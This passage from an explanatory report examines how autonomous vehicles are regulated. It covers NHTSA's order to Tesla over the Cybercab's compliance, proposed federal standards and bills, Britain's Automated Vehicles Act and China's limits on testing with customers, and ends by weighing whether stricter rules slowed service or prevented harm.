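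A week later NHTSA issued a special order, which carries more legal force than an ordinary request. The agency made 21 requests, required Tesla to answer under oath, and threatened penalties of up to $139 million for incomplete or untruthful answers, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). In one request, the agency asked which standards Tesla thinks do not apply to a car without a driver.

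Tesla's most likely defence is that rules about a driver's controls have no purpose in a car that nobody can drive. This is sensible as policy, since mirrors positioned for a driver do not help passengers. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, agrees that such cars do not need mirrors, and has also said that the standards do not directly require a steering wheel.

The wording on brakes is harder to get around. The standard requires service brakes to be "activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA considered this problem in 2016, when Google asked how the standards applied to a car without controls. The agency was willing to treat the software as the driver, but concluded that it would have to change the foot control requirement through rulemaking. It proposed that change only in June 2026 and had not completed it when the Cybercab entered service. Zoox's exemption from the brake standard also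 suggests that the standard still applies.

Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that NHTSA asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the Cybercab. If Tesla fitted pedals for certification and then removed them, it could also argue that the car complied when certified. But federal law limits when companies can disable required safety equipment.

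Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla answered, but the public version of its reply is one sentence stating that the whole file is confidential business information. NHTSA had announced no violation by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026), and does not appear to have published a finding by early December. Tesla meanwhile planned to deliver Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of the year.

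Elon Musk wants to build Cybercabs by the million, but an exemption would cap them at 2,500 a year. Axios describes Tesla as betting that its reading of the rules will survive, or that the government will change them before the dispute matters. The second looks more likely. In July NHTSA gave itself the power to exempt vehicles built before an exemption takes effect, which might let Tesla get an exemption for the first thousand cars.

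*Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) quotes Ann Carlson, who used to run NHTSA, as saying the audit probably showed that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". Zoox had made the same argument as Tesla, then dropped it and accepted a cap. If Tesla keeps its fleet running until the rules change, other companies will learn that applying for permission puts them at a disadvantage.

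The audit will not show whether the Cybercab drives safely, because NHTSA could find that it meets or violates the brake standard regardless of how well it drives. To stop it for driving badly, the agency would have to open a defect investigation after incidents on the road.

### New federal standards

NHTSA is trying to deal with both problems by removing requirements that make no sense without a driver and writing the first requirements for the driving itself. It is further ahead with the removals. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, it has proposed changes to standards on gear shifting, wipers and defrosting, tyre labels and brakes, and plans more on controls, lighting, mirrors, stability control and sun visors. It expects that exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it has finished.

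If the old requirements end before the new ones take effect, companies like Zoox will no longer need exemptions, and NHTSA will lose its main way of imposing conditions on how they operate. NHTSA could keep the conditions on existing exemptions until those exemptions expire, but a new entrant would face no such conditions.

The July 2026 plan for rules on driving starts with a list of "behavioral competencies", the things a car must be able to do in traffic, with a test for each. Morrison wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but the consortium that is supposed to supply data for the standards has three years of funding, which would last past that date.

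Self-certification makes these standards unusually hard to write. The law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, because a manufacturer has to know before sale whether its car passes. Morrison said in a Bloomberg interview, republished by Claims Journal, that a company should be able to tell this "with certainty". Engineers can write an objective test for stopping at a school bus with flashing lights, but writing one for driving cautiously past a queue of parents dropping off children is much harder, as the Santa Monica collision shows. If NHTSA sets only the tests it can define precisely, developers may train their cars to pass those and neglect behaviour that is harder to measure. An approval authority can use a looser standard because someone will judge each car.

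For now, NHTSA relies on warnings and recalls. In July 2026 Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police, firefighters and other first responders, and told them to fix it immediately. He said emergency crews do not bring extra people to move a stalled robotaxi. Zoox recalled its vehicles over the smoke problem after the letter, so the warning may have had some effect. But it came slowly. San Francisco's fire department had been complaining about the same behaviour since at least 2023, and the danger of blocking a fire engine was clear without a long crash record.

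### Congress and the power of the states

Several bills would change this arrangement. The BUILD 250 Act, which a House committee released in draft on 18 May 2026, would require a safety case for automated commercial vehicles such as lorries. According to Baker Donelson, the manufacturer would have to show that its vehicle was at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver, describe its safety management, and explain how the vehicle detects pedestrians and reaches a safe stop. The draft would also require reports of crashes in which a vehicle is towed away.

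The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, covers cars. It would also require safety cases, but it would raise the exemption cap from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year and stop states from regulating how automated driving systems perform. A third bill, Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, is narrower. It would set national standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

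None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026, and Baker Donelson described the efforts in Congress as stalled. The House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, with a cap that would have risen to 100,000 and similar limits on the states, but the Senate never voted on it.

Companies have a good reason to want one national rule. A lorry that crosses four states may have to satisfy four sets of requirements, and most states have fewer specialists than NHTSA. The argument for state power is that the federal government has not yet set any requirements for how the vehicles drive. If Congress overrode California's permits now, it would replace a working check with a promise of one. A federal safety case would be a fair exchange only if somebody had to review it and could refuse it. If the company just had to write one and keep it on file, the requirement would be closer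 to another form of self-certification.

NHTSA may be able to displace state rules without Congress, because federal law bars states from departing from a federal standard on the same aspect of performance. No federal standard yet covers how a car drives, so California's rules have little to conflict with. Once NHTSA issues its behavioural tests, a developer could argue that they override parts of California's permit conditions, even if the tests are much weaker. NHTSA has said it wants a single national standard to end the "patchwork" of state rules. Federal standards are less likely to block lawsuits, because the same law preserves ordinary injury claims, like the one in which a jury held Tesla partly responsible for Naibel Benavides Leon's death.

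### Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, after a Law Commissions review that began in 2018. Before authorising a vehicle, officials must use a published set of safety principles to judge whether it can drive itself "safely and legally". The principles must hold vehicles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers and aim to make roads safer overall.

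"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In British law, a driver commits careless driving by falling below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, so judges have decades of experience applying almost the same standard to real manoeuvres. Applying it still takes judgement, and a manufacturer could not run a test that settled with certainty whether a car met it, so it would probably fail the American requirement that standards be objective.

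The Act also requires each authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the vehicle keeps meeting the test while it is authorised. If a software update makes the cars worse at recognising school crossings, the company is in breach, and no official has to show that someone was hurt. The regulator can demand changes, impose a fine, or suspend the authorisation. A person sitting in the car generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives while it is driving itself, which avoids the position Rafaela Vasquez was in.

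The British Act differs most sharply from American law in its provisions on honesty. A company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds information it was required to give. Senior managers can be personally liable, and the penalties are heavier if the deception is linked to a death or serious injury. In the United States, Cruise was fined for its incomplete reports under a general law on false records. Under the British Act, prosecutors could also ask which managers had known about the dragging and let the report go out. The Act separately restricts marketing that could make drivers think a car can drive itself when it cannot.

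Britain therefore uses permission to make enforcement easier, because a company accepts duties in return for authorisation and can lose that authorisation if it breaks them.

The scheme's weakness is that nobody has tested it yet. The government aimed to have it fully in force in the second half of 2027, about nine years after the review began. It brought forward a permit scheme for small passenger pilots to 2026, and Autonomous Vehicle International dates the launch of the country's first autonomous rides, by Uber and the British developer Wayve, to 3 September 2026. Tesla happened to launch the Cybercab on the same day.

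### China's limits on testing with customers

China's government has been strict about carmakers testing unfinished driver assistance features on their customers, which American regulators allow. Chinese carmakers had been competing to release new features, sometimes by inviting thousands of owners to try unfinished versions. In February 2025 the industry ministry and the market regulator tightened their supervision of software updates. A month later a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three students. According to Xiaomi, the car's driver assistance had been on until seconds before the crash.

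On 16 April the ministry called in about 60 representatives of the car industry. It told them to stop using customers to test driver assistance, to test new versions properly, and to get official approval before sending them to cars already sold. It also told them not to advertise such systems as "autonomous" or "smart" driving. Tesla built its Full Self-Driving software in North America largely by the method the ministry was forbidding.

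The Chinese rule deals with a real danger, because owners have no training as test drivers and nobody supervises them. But if officials must approve every update, a company that finds a fault on Monday may not be able to fix it that week, so the system needs a fast route for urgent repairs. A ministry that promotes the country's carmakers also may not judge them strictly.

China has allowed some automated driving. In December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 cars, one limited to 50 km/h in traffic jams and the other to 80 km/h, on specified roads in Chongqing and Beijing. City governments had already been licensing robotaxis for years. Baidu, the largest operator, reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025, a number similar to Waymo's at the time.

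### Did stricter rules slow service or prevent harm?

Arizona and California offer the cleanest comparison because Waymo has worked in both. It opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020 without needing a state permit. In San Francisco, it could not charge the public for driverless rides until August 2023, when it got the last of its state approvals. Permits explain some of the nearly three-year gap, but San Francisco is also a harder place to drive, and Waymo was introducing a new vehicle there. Waymo now runs a large driverless service in California, so the state's rules did not keep the industry away.

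There is less evidence that California's permits prevented dangerous tests. The state forced Uber off its roads in December 2016 for lacking a permit, but gave it one three months later, a year before the Tempe crash. Cruise also had all its permits when its car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The application process did not reveal either company's main weaknesses.

The permits were more useful after something had gone wrong. The California DMV suspended Cruise 11 days after it received the full video. NHTSA issues no permit to a company that uses ordinary cars, so it has nothing to suspend. It began investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses in October 2025 and was still asking in November 2026 whether the recall had worked, while the cars kept running. The cases differ in seriousness, and Waymo had tried to repair the fault, but a regulator that can suspend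 a permit can act much faster than one that has to build a case for a recall.

Comparisons between countries provide weaker evidence. By the end of 2022, Tesla had offered Full Self-Driving to everyone in North America who had bought the option, while most European owners were still waiting for approval three years later. American cars using the system ran red lights, a danger Europeans avoided, but nobody knows whether Europeans would have had more or fewer crashes with it. China has no public crash database like NHTSA's, so outsiders cannot check whether the 2025 limits reduced injuries.

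Great Britain's roads are also safer than America's, with about 0.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, less than half the American rate. The same robotaxi would probably prevent fewer deaths per mile there, so a year's delay would do less harm. A car has to drive better there to match the drivers it replaces.

Delay has also done little direct harm so far because fleets have been small. By Waymo's own estimate, a country that had refused its whole programme through June 2026 would have had about 55 more crashes with a serious injury or death. If RAND is right, the greater harm would come later, over years when millions of cars could have been driving more safely. A country can avoid part of that harm by importing cars that developers have already improved elsewhere.

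A strict country's record cannot be judged on its own, because its regulators may rely on evidence gathered under looser rules elsewhere. British officials deciding whether to authorise a Waymo car can study 271 million driverless miles from American cities. Waymo was able to drive those miles because Arizona and later California let it operate before anyone could prove it was safe. People in Phoenix and San Francisco bore the risk of producing this evidence, which is partly why Britain can ask for more of it.
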